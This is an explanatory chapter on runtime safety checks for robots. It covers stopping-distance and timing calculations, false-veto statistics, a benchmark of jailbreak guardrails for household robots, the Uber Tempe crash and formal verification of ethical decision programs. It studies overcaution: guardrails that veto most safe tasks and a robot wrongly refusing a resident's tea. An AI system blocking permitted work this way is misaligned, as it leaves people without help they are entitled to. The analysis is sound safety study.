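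A robot that issues a movement command every 20 milliseconds issues 6,000 commands during a two-minute tea run. A nurse who spent two seconds approving each one would need three hours and twenty minutes. Even a check that runs once a second, like the one in the button game, would need 120 approvals, which would be more work than carrying the tea herself. People can still make decisions that allow time for thought, such as whether to pour at all. For faster decisions, they have to set limits beforehand or review what happened afterwards.

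Limits set in advance don't cover situations nobody foresaw or people whose cases differ from the one the limits assume. The Andersons would not let a machine act alone where ethicists disagree about the right behaviour. That would stop a robot from acting alone in the case of the fourth glass of wine, and probably in the case of the open cup. Another option is for the robot to freeze whenever a moral question comes up. Fossa objects that such a machine would not really be autonomous and would lose much of its appeal. It would also have to recognise moral questions, which takes some of the judgement that supporters of this view want to keep out of the robot.

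A review after a robot scalds someone can establish who was to blame and lead to better limits, but it can't undo the injury. Aijaz points out that people usually contest a system only after it is in public use and has made millions of decisions, and that a problem is much easier to contest when it affects a community rather than one individual. A care home resident is one individual, so her problem is harder to contest. If the robot burns her, there will be an investigation, but if it wrongly refuses her tea every night, nobody is injured, and nobody will review the refusals unless she complains or someone reads the log unprompted.

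## Whether the check finishes in time

If a robot carries tea at 1 metre per second towards a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks by 2.6 millimetres every millisecond. If the robot waits for a check to finish before it brakes, the gap keeps shrinking at that rate while the check runs. SLEEC@run.time takes 76 milliseconds on average, during which the gap shrinks by about 20 centimetres.

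### How much room a delay takes up

Factories already have a method for this calculation called speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops a robot so that it comes to rest before a person can reach it. The international standards body ISO (2025) now sets out the required distance in Annex L of ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the method was previously in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. ISO 10218-2 covers industrial workplaces where public access is barred or restricted and the people allowed in are working adults. It doesn't cover care homes, although the same physics applies there.

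*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists the terms of the formula:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z

S is the distance at which the robot must start to react. The person approaches at speed v_h and the robot at v_r. T_r is the system's reaction time, T_s is how long the robot takes to brake, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C allows for a hand that gets past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions.

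Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking of 2.5 m/s² and a single margin of 0.25 m for C and Z together. A robot moving at 1 m/s then needs 0.4 seconds to stop, and the distance adds up as follows:

- the person walks 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.4) = 0.88 m;
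- the robot travels 0.15 m before it brakes and 0.20 m while braking;
- the margin adds 0.25 m, for a total of 1.48 m.

An extra 76 milliseconds of reaction time raises the total to 1.68 m. The robot could instead keep the original distance and drive more slowly. Parma and colleagues give the standard formula for the highest permitted speed at distance d, with braking a:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT_r − v_h

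At 1.48 m this gives a limit of 1 m/s, as it should. An extra 76 milliseconds of delay lowers the limit to 0.84 m/s, and an extra 220 milliseconds lowers it to 0.57 m/s. If the total reaction time exceeds 0.77 seconds, the person can cover all the spare distance before the robot starts to brake, so the robot shouldn't be moving towards her at all.

A delay matters less when movements are slow. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes a hand moving at 0.8 m/s and an arm moving at 0.3 m/s. If the arm brakes at a constant rate, its figures give a distance of about 35 centimetres, and a delay of 76 milliseconds would add only 8 centimetres.

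The formula is also pessimistic, because it assumes that the person keeps walking straight at the robot. In a simulation of a little over four hours, Parma and colleagues found that a robot following this rule averaged 15% of its normal speed and completed 41 laps of its task. One of their controllers, which predicts the gap from the person's measured acceleration, completed 994 laps, although it strayed a long way from the planned path. Better measurements of people can therefore offset some of the extra distance that a slow check requires.

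The robot's stopping time may also be hard to determine. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a simpler formula from ISO 13855 to position a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it. The standard assumes that people walk at 1.6 m/s and reach at 2 m/s. A humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing policy and where it is in its stride, so the paper uses the longest measured time and does not claim a certified distance.

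### Average times and hard deadlines

A hard deadline is one that a system must never miss. A delay of 10 milliseconds hardly matters when a robot is choosing between a cup and a mug, but it matters a great deal when the robot has to brake. To guarantee that a program meets a hard deadline, engineers need to know its worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on a given computer with any permitted input. They cannot rely on the average time or the slowest run in a test, because a slower run may still be possible.

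In the timings that De Sanctis and colleagues published for SLEEC@run.time, the slowest runs took far longer than the average. The rule engine averaged 1.68 milliseconds but once took 64, and the program that calls it averaged 43.6 but once took 297. The slowest complete response still took only 104 milliseconds, because most changes in conditions trigger no obligation and the 297-millisecond run evidently followed one of those. A similar delay could occur when an obligation is triggered.

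Testing gives only limited reassurance. If 750 independent cases all finish within 104 milliseconds, an engineer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 case in 250 will take longer. At 20 checks a second, that still allows one late check every 12 or 13 seconds.

To prove an upper bound, engineers need a program whose every step has a known maximum. Several common components make this difficult:

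- **Networks.** A wireless message may need resending, and other traffic can hold it up. De Sanctis and colleagues measured an average round trip of 3.4 milliseconds over Wi-Fi, but an average sets no limit.
- **Garbage collection.** Languages such as Java and Python reclaim unused memory automatically, and this can pause the program at a moment the programmer did not choose.
- **Large models.** These usually run on graphics processors that other programs may also be using. Models that produce text also take longer when the text is longer. Li and colleagues note a similar problem in robot policies that write out an action piece by piece, because the delay grows with the number of values in the action. A check that explains its verdict before giving it would have this problem too.

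The running time of optimisation is easier to bound, although a solver may need more rounds of calculation for some scenes than for others. Engineers can cap the number of rounds, but then they need a fallback for when the solver stops without a valid answer.

An average can also hide a long delay that recurs at regular intervals. Agarwal's robot arm system needs, on average, about 20 milliseconds of computing in each 50-millisecond cycle. But the policy supplies ten actions at a time, and if the robot waits for each new batch, it stalls for 177 milliseconds.

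### A filter with almost no time to spare

A safety filter for a learned policy has to distinguish the object the robot should pick up from the objects it should avoid. Asking a vision-language model to do this takes so long that some filters ask only once, at the start of a task. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a way to update the answer while the robot moves.

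Their method identifies the target from the policy's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of an image contributes to the next calculation. They examined the many units that compute these weights in π0.5, which Agarwal also used, and found one that consistently gave a high weight to the object the arm was approaching. The filter adds up this unit's weights over recent images and exempts the object with the most attention for its size. If the top two scores are too close, it exempts neither object. A conventional safety filter then keeps the robot's hand away from everything else and triggers an emergency stop if no safe command exists. It does not protect the rest of the arm, and the elbow sometimes hit things.

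Park and colleagues timed each part over 200 control steps.

| Part of the check | Average time |
|---|---|
| Find the objects in the camera image | 19.3 ms |
| Work out their positions from depth measurements | 9.1 ms |
| Identify the target | 9.4 ms |
| Solve for the smallest safe change to the command | 11.4 ms |
| Total, as reported | 49.3 ms |

The robot issues a command every 50 milliseconds, so the check finishes with 0.7 milliseconds to spare on average. Extracting the attention weights takes another 0.8 milliseconds, which Park and colleagues count as part of running the policy. If the check has to wait for the extraction, the average total time is just over 50 milliseconds.

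The margin is so thin that many individual steps probably overrun. If the times followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, about 44% of steps would miss the deadline. Cutting that to 1% would require an average of around 38 milliseconds. The real spread may be smaller, but Park and colleagues report only averages. They suggest a lighter object detector or lower-resolution images, but either could make the filter less accurate.

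The result also depends on powerful hardware. The policy takes 243 milliseconds to produce eight actions, or about 30 milliseconds per action, and it ran on a separate graphics card from the filter. If one processor ran both in turn, each step would take about 80 milliseconds. The policy runs once per eight actions, so new attention weights would arrive only every 400 milliseconds, even though the filter updates the objects' positions at every step.

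Still, frequent updates help. Park and colleagues compared their filter with one that received the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. The table gives the share of simulated runs with a collision, averaged over four groups of tasks.

| Obstacle | No filter | Position fixed at the start | Attention-guided filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays still | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Moves for 1.5 seconds | 76% | 71% | 27% |

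The fixed filter did slightly better when the obstacle was still, presumably because its information was perfect. When the obstacle moved, the filter was barely better than no filter.

### What takes the time

The next table compares how long several kinds of check take. The times come from hardware ranging from a laptop to a data-centre graphics card, so small differences mean little. The last column gives the distance a person and a robot would close at 2.6 m/s if the robot kept moving while it waited for the result.

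| Check | Typical time | Slowest reported | Runs once per | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier scores an action (Tabbara and colleagues) | 0.4 ms | – | command | 1 mm |
| The same, including image processing and a safe replacement | 43 ms | – | command | 11 cm |
| The same, with a search for the closest safe action | 220 ms | – | command | 57 cm |
| Optimisation alone (Agarwal) | 2.0 ms | 2.2 ms (99th percentile) | command | 5 mm |
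| Optimisation with object tracking (Park and colleagues) | 49 ms | – | command | 13 cm |
| Rule lookup alone (De Sanctis and colleagues) | 1.7 ms | 64 ms | plan decision | 4 mm |
| Rule lookup with messages and updates | 76 ms | 104 ms | plan decision | 20 cm |
| Vision-language model names the hazard (Agarwal) | 1,146 ms | 1,154 ms (99th percentile) | episode | 3 m |

Applying a rule, solving for a safe command or scoring an action takes only a millisecond or two in most of these systems, but establishing the facts takes much longer. The rule engine accounts for about 2% of SLEEC@run.time's delay, and the classifier for about 1% of the 43 milliseconds. A faster rule engine would therefore save a care robot little time if it still has to work out whether the resident is awake.

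Agarwal's vision-language model takes 1.1 seconds per episode. It identifies the hazard once, before the arm moves, so this time delays the start of the task but does not reduce clearance. The same model would be far too slow to check every command.

### Ways to gain time, and their costs

A robot can check each step of its plan before starting it. A step such as "carry the tea to her chair" takes many seconds, so even a one-second check beforehand adds little delay. But the approval has to hold for the whole step, and the check can't account for a toddler who runs into the corridor halfway through.

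Some of the computation can be done ahead of time. RoboGuard, for example, works out its constraints for a building before it checks a plan. Tabbara and colleagues suggest training a network to output the closest safe action directly. This would replace the slow search in their filter with computation during training, but the network's answer would only be approximate. The filter could also skip the search and use the first safe action available, but in the camera-based version this cut the share of completed three-block stacks from 52% to 33%.

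**A check can examine several queued actions together.** A policy that supplies ten actions at 20 per second keeps the robot busy for half a second. Suppose the policy takes 177 milliseconds to produce the next ten and the check takes 220 milliseconds to examine them. Both can finish while the robot carries out the previous batch, so the robot never has to wait. However, the first new action is then based on an image at least 397 milliseconds old, and the last on one at least 847 milliseconds old. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 1.4 metres in 847 milliseconds.

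**A fast monitor can run alongside a slower check.** Agarwal's system runs the optimisation on every command, a 3.1-millisecond tracking update on every fifth command, and the detector and vision-language model once per episode. Tracking was more useful than rerunning the detector during the task, which led to about as many collisions as never updating the hazard's position. The software rejected correct new positions if the hazard had moved too far since the last accepted one.

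For the tea, a fast monitor could enforce distance and speed while a slower model checks whether the resident should have an open cup. If the robot has 10 metres to travel at half a metre per second, the model has 20 seconds. The robot can fill the cup and set off before the model finishes, because it can still take the tea back, but it needs the verdict before it hands her the cup. If none arrives in time, the robot should put the tea on the table and call a carer. If it treated a missing verdict as approval, every action would go ahead whenever the model crashed.

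This arrangement also keeps the slow check from lengthening the robot's stopping distance. SLEEC@run.time's 76 milliseconds add 20 centimetres only if the robot waits for the rule check before stopping. If a separate monitor can stop the robot on its own, only that monitor's reaction time adds to the distance. The arrangement works less well for harms the fast monitor can't measure. A robot can read out a resident's medical data before the slow check finishes, and stopping the robot then doesn't undo the disclosure.

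### When an old verdict becomes unsafe

A verdict describes the scene at the moment the sensors measured it. For distance, the longest time the robot can rely on it follows from the same calculation as before:

maximum age = (d − S) / (v_h + v_r)

Here d is the measured distance and S is the distance the robot needs to stop. If S is 1.48 m and the closing speed is 2.6 m/s, a verdict that the robot may continue stays valid for 1.35 seconds when the person is 5 metres away, which is just enough time for a vision-language model that takes 1.15 seconds. At 2 metres, the verdict expires after 0.2 seconds, and the model's answer would arrive almost a second too late.

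Agarwal tested the effect of the age of position data directly, using a hazard that moved at 5 centimetres per second. The collision rate was 23% to 25% when the hazard's position was updated anywhere from every command to once a second, 28% when it was updated every two seconds, and 30% when it was updated every four seconds or not at all.

One update a second was enough in that test because the hazard moved only 5 centimetres between updates. ISO 13855 assumes that a reaching hand moves at 2 m/s. At that speed, a resident's hand would cover the same 5 centimetres in 25 milliseconds, which is half of one control cycle. Designers therefore can't assume that an update interval that is safe for slow-moving objects is also safe for people.

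Other verdicts expire when the facts behind them change, however little time has passed. The resident may agree to an open cup and fall asleep before the robot returns, or a nurse may record a new limit on hot drinks while the tea is on its way. A sensible system would store those facts with each approval and withdraw the approval when one of them changes. Just before the handover, it would also recheck anything that could have changed unnoticed, such as whether the resident is awake.

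### Which views work at which speeds

In the fastest control loops, only a small safety monitor is practical. Franka's arm leaves an outside program about 300 microseconds per cycle, too little even for Agarwal's 2-millisecond optimisation, so a check there has to be as simple as a speed cap. Parma and colleagues run their distance controller 500 times a second, and it brakes as hard as the motors allow if it can't find a safe command. At 20 commands a second, a robot has time for fuller optimisation. Learned filters need powerful hardware and even then only just finish in time.

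Explicit rules could run at that speed too if the facts were already available, because looking up a rule usually takes less than 2 milliseconds. In their present form they suit decisions about the plan, where a delay of a tenth of a second does no harm. An AI model that judges the whole scene needs about a second or more, so it can review an instruction or a plan but is too slow to control braking. People need seconds at best, and minutes if a nurse has to come from another floor, so during a task they can only decide questions that can wait.

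The time available for the slower views depends mostly on where the robot can safely wait. It can wait ten minutes for a nurse with the cup on a tray, but hardly at all with its arm stretched out over the resident's lap, so the decision about the open cup has to come before the arm moves.

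## How often the check is wrong and what a wrong veto costs

The false-veto rate is the share of acceptable actions that a check blocks, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. When a robot stops in front of a nurse, she wants to know how likely it is that something is really wrong, and neither rate measures that.

### Why most vetoes are false

Suppose a care robot checks its actions once a second, or 28,800 times in an eight-hour shift. If the false-veto rate is 0.1%, the robot stops unnecessarily about 29 times a shift. Suppose also that one action in a million is harmful, or about one every 35 shifts, and that the check catches 99% of these. Over 35 shifts, the staff would deal with about 1,000 false vetoes and one correct one.

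The general formula is

share of vetoes that are correct = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

where h is the share of actions that are harmful, c is the share of harmful actions that the check catches, and f is the false-veto rate. Catching every harmful action instead of 99% would barely change the result. Cutting f to one in a million would make about half of the vetoes correct. The other way to improve the ratio is to run the check where hazards are more common. The table keeps c at 99% and f at 0.1%.

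| Share of checked actions that are harmful | Share of vetoes that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% |

The last row matters because many test sets contain about as many harmful cases as harmless ones. A check whose vetoes are almost always right in such a test can, with the same software, issue 999 wrong vetoes out of every 1,000 in a care home, where harmful cases are much rarer.

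Current models also have false-veto rates well above 0.1%. The best vision-language model that Tabbara and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless images. At one check a second, that rate would produce nearly 1,400 false vetoes per shift.

These calculations treat the checks as independent, but real checks are not. If the software mistakes a coat on a hook for a person, it will probably repeat the mistake every second until the robot has passed the coat. Twenty-nine false vetoes could therefore be 29 separate interruptions or a single half-minute pause, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

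### When a doubtful veto is still worth it

A check that is nearly always wrong may still be worth having. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, H the cost of the harm and F the cost of a false veto. Blocking the action is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + H)

If a scald is 1,000 times as bad as a late cup of tea, the robot should stop whenever the probability of a scald is above about 0.1%. In the example above, the probability that a veto is correct is also about 0.1%, so the check prevents roughly as much harm as it causes.

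The harm F from a wrong veto depends on the fallback. If the robot pauses for two seconds and looks again, F is tiny and designers can use a very sensitive check. F is much larger if the robot brakes violently or abandons the task, and larger still if the veto overrides someone's own decision. A resident who understands the risk and is refused her open cup loses more than a few minutes, and people will disagree about how much more.

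### Six guardrails on safe tasks

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guardrails on the same simulated household robot. A language model turned each instruction into a plan, a list of small actions, and the guardrail inspected the instruction, the plan or each action. The team measured false vetoes on 300 safe household tasks.

The table gives false-veto rates with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner. The times, which exclude the planner and the simulator, come from runs with GPT-4o. Llama Guard and EMBGuard can also check plans, but the veto rates here are for checks on the instruction text.

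| Guardrail | What it checks, and how | Safe tasks vetoed | Guardrail's own time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Instruction, with a trained classifier | 2.7% | Under 1 s |
| RoboGuard | Plan, with rules that a language model turns into logic | 3.3% | 7.6 s |
| AgentSpec | Each action, with fixed rules | 3.7% | Almost none |
| MADRA | Instruction, with a debate between language models | 5.7% | 9.7 s |
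| EMBGuard | Instruction, with a trained classifier | 18.1% | Under 1 s |
| RoboSafe | Each action, with tests that a language model generates | 74.9% | 22.8 s |

RoboSafe, by far the strictest of the six, vetoed even more safe tasks (91%) when GPT-4o did the planning. The robot then completed 11.3% of safe tasks, compared with 64.8% with no guardrail and 63.8% with AgentSpec. The planner failed more than a third of safe tasks even with no guardrail, and AgentSpec's false vetoes added few failures.

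The rate of wrong vetoes depends heavily on the stage at which the check runs. Again with DeepSeek, Llama Guard vetoed 2.7% of safe tasks when it read the instruction and 18.4% when it read the plan. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context. For example, "pick up the knife" sounds riskier than "make a sandwich".

The rates are per task, so they are not comparable with the 0.1% per check in the earlier example. If a task takes ten actions and errors are independent, a 0.1% false-veto rate per action interrupts 1% of tasks. Under the same assumptions, RoboSafe's 91% per task corresponds to a false veto on about one action in five.

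Three hundred tasks are also too few to establish a very low rate. A guardrail that vetoed none of them could still have a true rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 safe tasks in a row without a veto.

Total running time can be misleading too, because a robot that refused every task would have the shortest time. With one version of EMBGuard, the robot took 4% less time on average than with no guardrail because blocked tasks ended early.

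Under hostile instructions, RoboGuard roughly halved the share of harmful outcomes, a much smaller reduction than its authors had reported in another setting.

A distance monitor can also be too cautious, which slows the robot down, as in the simulation by Parma and colleagues. Much of that slowing was unnecessary, but nobody would count it as thousands of false vetoes.

### When the picture is out of date

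The check can reach a wrong verdict if a camera freezes or sends its images late. For example, a robot might release a cup after the resident has let go, because its last image still shows her hand around the handle.

In *ActFovea*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the robot's joint sensors to detect old images. The sensors report where the arm is, so software can work out where the gripper should appear in the image and how far it should have moved since the last command. If the arm has moved but the gripper in the image hasn't, the image is probably old. A still image alone isn't enough to tell, since the robot may have paused.

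When images are late, ActFovea shifts the picture towards where the gripper should be and runs the robot's policy on the corrected image. It then tests the resulting movements for direction, size and smoothness before the arm carries them out. It can also slow the arm or make the robot replan sooner. When the image stays frozen, ActFovea abandons the task and holds the arm still, sometimes after one small backward movement.

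The team tested it on 40 simulated tasks with π0, a vision-language-action model, running each condition 2,000 times. They also tried a simple rule that holds the arm still whenever the images are old or repeated. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Condition | Policy alone | Hold when images are old | ActFovea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 93.0% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| Images always three frames late | 76.2% | 0% | 86.0% |
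| A pattern covers part of the image | 49.3% | 48.5% | 90.3% |
| Movements drift from the plan | 83.1% | 84.9% | 90.1% |

False vetoes can stop a robot from completing any tasks, as they did here. Each hold followed the rule because the images were old, but the robot could have completed about three-quarters of the tasks by ignoring the delay.

When images freeze, the robot should do the opposite and stop. Without protection, the policy kept moving and failed in 97% of runs. ActFovea stopped the arm in all 2,000 runs, on average two actions after detecting the problem. When the team removed the safe stop, the arm took another 259 actions. The simple rule held the arm still most of the time but never ended the task, and Yu and colleagues count all of those runs as unprotected failures. That seems right, because a robot that waits indefinitely without calling anyone has not dealt with the problem.

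ActFovea's results come from simulations with disturbances that the team designed. The simulated network delay was a constant three frames, but a real network's delays would vary. The safe stop limits how much the arm moves, but Yu and colleagues don't claim that it avoids collisions.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

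- **5.6 seconds before impact:** the radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
- **5.2 to 2.5 seconds:** the classification switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". The software discarded her earlier positions at each switch, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.
- **1.2 seconds:** the software predicted that she would be in the car's path and registered an emergency. The car was travelling at 43 mph.
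- **0.2 seconds:** the software sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually.
- **0.02 seconds:** the operator took the steering wheel, at 39 mph.

Uber deliberately built in the one-second gap before the alert, which it called action suppression. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the software withheld the braking for one second without alerting the operator that the delay had begun. In that time, the software could recheck the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

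A car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash, so the fear of false alarms was reasonable. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not attribute these to false alarms.

Removing the delay alone would probably have changed little. The software was also set to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision completely, and by then it could not do so within its limits. Judging roughly from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began. Braking from that moment within the software's limits would have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to the low 30s, because the software had to increase the braking slowly. With the faster increase that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

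Volvo had fitted the car with another emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies were concerned that the radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, so a small, independent monitor might well have saved her life.

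The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying an action can be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It objected that Uber combined the delay with a rule against braking when braking could only make a crash less severe, which removed a layer of protection.

Uber dropped action suppression when it resumed testing. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company said false alarms had not increased. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the cars were driving a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph and Uber had changed many other things at the same time.

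One of those changes was to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that the software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before. An early warning also makes a false alarm less harmful, because the car can slow gently. Better perception can reduce both kinds of error, whereas a delay reduces one by increasing the other.

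### When stopping is dangerous

Most factory machines are safe once they lose power, so engineers can certify a simple power cut as the fallback. A walking humanoid that loses power falls, possibly onto the person the veto should protect. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* calls this problem the "fail-passive gap". To stop safely, the robot has to keep its balance until it is standing still, using a control policy that may itself be at fault.

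Even a working controller cannot stop a humanoid robot safely from every position. A robot leaning forward in mid-stride may have to take another step first. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines a "safe-stoppable envelope", the set of states from which the fallback controller can reliably bring the robot to a stable posture, and proposes training a neural network to recognise those states. An emergency stop can come at any moment, so the robot has to stay inside the envelope whenever it is working.

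*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) covers what a robot does when it receives a stop command. One network brings the robot to a standing stop, and two others estimate whether that is still possible. If it isn't, the robot switches to a separate policy for falling. In simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states and failed from about 6,500.

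The paper gives a false-positive rate of 3.89%, which presumably means the estimators judged about one unstoppable state in 26 to be stoppable. It also reports that 99.78% of positive verdicts were correct, a figure that is high partly because most of the states were stoppable.

Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, uses a Category 1 stop, in which the motors keep their power while the robot slows down and then lose it, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. The company doesn't consider this enough, and its *Built for the Real World* states that every Digit in the field works behind physical barriers when its movement or stability could endanger people. A standard for robots that need power to stay balanced is due around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea.

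Barriers don't help when a robot's job is to hold someone. Suppose it is lifting a resident out of her chair when a check detects too much force on her arm. If the robot freezes, she is left half-standing with her weight on the sore arm, and if it lets go, she falls. The safest response is probably to lower her slowly back into the chair, which means keeping up the movement and the pressure on her arm for a few more seconds. A veto based only on the next command would block this.

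### Choosing the fallback

No single fallback suits every veto.

| Fallback | Where it works well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | A fixed arm with brakes and nobody in its grip | A balancing robot falls |
| Hold still with the power on | A short wait for a new image or a second check | The robot traps someone or blocks a corridor |
| Stop under control, then cut the power | A humanoid with room to take another step | It takes time and fails from some positions |
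| Move back or put the load down | A robot carrying tea towards a person | The robot moves while its information is in doubt |
| Make a new plan | A veto before the robot has moved | The new plan takes time and may also be unsafe |
| Ask a person | A question about consent or competence | Nobody answers |

If a faulty part caused the veto, the fallback should not rely on that part. Backing away is sensible when a person comes too close, but risky when the camera has frozen, because the robot can't detect anyone behind it. Most robots will need several fallbacks and a rule for choosing between them, and that rule can also be wrong.

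A good fallback can rescue part of a task. With GPT-4o, RoboSafe intervened in all but 9% of the safe tasks, yet the robot completed 11.3% of them. At least 2% of the safe tasks therefore succeeded after a false veto, presumably because RoboSafe can suggest a corrected action. Similarly, if the robot's fallback is to put the tea on the table, a false veto only means that the resident has to reach for it.

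### Living with a robot that refuses too often

If a carer needs two minutes to deal with each of 29 false vetoes, they take up almost an hour of her shift. She will soon learn that pressing "allow" without looking is right 999 times out of 1,000. If she does that for nine vetoes in ten, the share of harmful actions that she and the robot stop between them drops from 99% to about 10%, even though the check's own error rates haven't changed.

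Uber's engineers also responded to false alarms with scepticism, but they built it into the software. The operator, by contrast, trusted the car too much. She had already completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and she spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail.

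A care home could have both problems with the same robot. In the example at the start of this section, the robot misses a hazard about once in nine and a half years of daily shifts, so no carer could stay alert for it. Meanwhile, the carer learns to ignore the robot's warnings because false vetoes happen every day. Asking her to supervise more closely won't solve this, and managers may not notice that she has stopped checking. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

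Residents also adapt to vetoes. A woman whose robot keeps refusing her an open cup may stop asking for one. The robot then records fewer vetoes, and anyone who reads only the totals will conclude that it has improved.

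## What a proof about the checker shows

Model checking covers every case in a model, whereas tests cover only the cases somebody tried. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with transitions between them, and writes a property in logic, such as "the robot never drives into the hole". Software then explores every state the model can reach and reports any sequence of transitions that breaks the property. If it finds none, the property holds throughout the model, including in combinations nobody would have thought to test.

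### A grid with a hole

Dennis and colleagues applied this method to Winfield's consequence engine, which simulates a robot's options and discards the ones that harm people. They rewrote the engine so that a model checker could explore every possible execution of the program. A real arena has infinitely many positions, so they replaced it with a five-by-five grid. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two simulated humans start along one edge. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

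The software proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans stay out of the hole, because sometimes one falls in. The robot's first move takes it to a far corner, which puts the hole between it and the second human. The team proved the narrower property that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to that human, it never afterwards believes that the human has fallen in. A second program, which calculates probabilities, found that the first human never falls and the second falls 71.9% of the time. The two results are consistent because the proved property doesn't cover a human the robot can't reach safely.

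In the model, at least one human always survives, whereas Winfield's physical robot failed to save either human in 42% of runs. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their coarse grid, which lets the robot cross the arena in one step. Dithering, the fault seen in Winfield's videos, therefore does not stop the modelled robot from reaching a human in time.

The team also tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions and let the model checker attach any combination of four outcomes to each: the human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, the human has a collision, or the robot has a collision. That makes 16 combinations per action and 65,536 in all. The engine chose an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole only when it predicted the same for the other three actions.

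Dennis, Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster proved a similar property for the program that chooses an autonomous vehicle's plans. The program never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical unless every available plan is unethical, in which case it picks the least unethical one. Their *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016) states the limit of such proofs, which show only that the agent picks the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

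### What the robot believes about the tea

A proof about what a robot "knows" concerns the information inside its program, which may be wrong. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues accept that nobody can show that a robot always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, and aim instead to show that it acts for the right reasons. Fisher similarly tells workshop audiences that verification covers what the agent tries to do and why.

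Suppose engineers have proved this about the care robot:

always (the robot believes the tea is too hot → it does not hand over the cup)

The resident's family wants a different guarantee:

always (the tea is too hot → the robot does not hand over the cup)

The family's guarantee follows only if the engineers can also show that the robot believes the tea is too hot whenever it is. Exploring the states of the decision program can't establish this, because it depends on the thermometer. An infrared sensor pointed at the outside of an insulated cup might read 40 °C while the tea is at 80 °C. The robot would then believe the tea is cool, hand it over and scald her, even though the program made no error of reasoning and the proof is still correct.

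The wording of the property also matters when a reading is missing. If the sensor returns nothing, the robot doesn't believe the tea is too hot, so the proved property lets it hand over the cup. A better property is "the robot hands over the cup only if it believes the tea is cool enough". This covers a sensor that returns nothing, but not one that reads 40 °C when the tea is at 80 °C.

Bremner and colleagues verified the decision module of a small humanoid robot that follows a version of Asimov's laws. This proof also assumes a good deal, because the model checker supplies every possible answer to questions such as "does task A leave the human closer to danger than task B?" but never runs the code that measures the distances. As printed, the definition behind that comparison favours the task that leaves the human closer to danger, which contradicts the explanation in the text. This is probably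 a misprint, because the robot protected the human in the experiments, but the proof would hold with either definition.

The team tried to prove that the robot always settles on some task, but the software quickly found a counterexample. If task A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no task is best and the robot picks none. The proof succeeded once the team assumed that such cycles never occur. They argue informally that this assumption is true of distances in ordinary space.

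### Faults in the rules themselves

A robot can follow its rules perfectly and still do harm if the rules are faulty. SLEEC rules express social and ethical norms in a "when, then, unless" form, and several tools check them for faults before installation.

| Fault | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, the robot must break one rule or another | A rule demands a call that another rule forbids |
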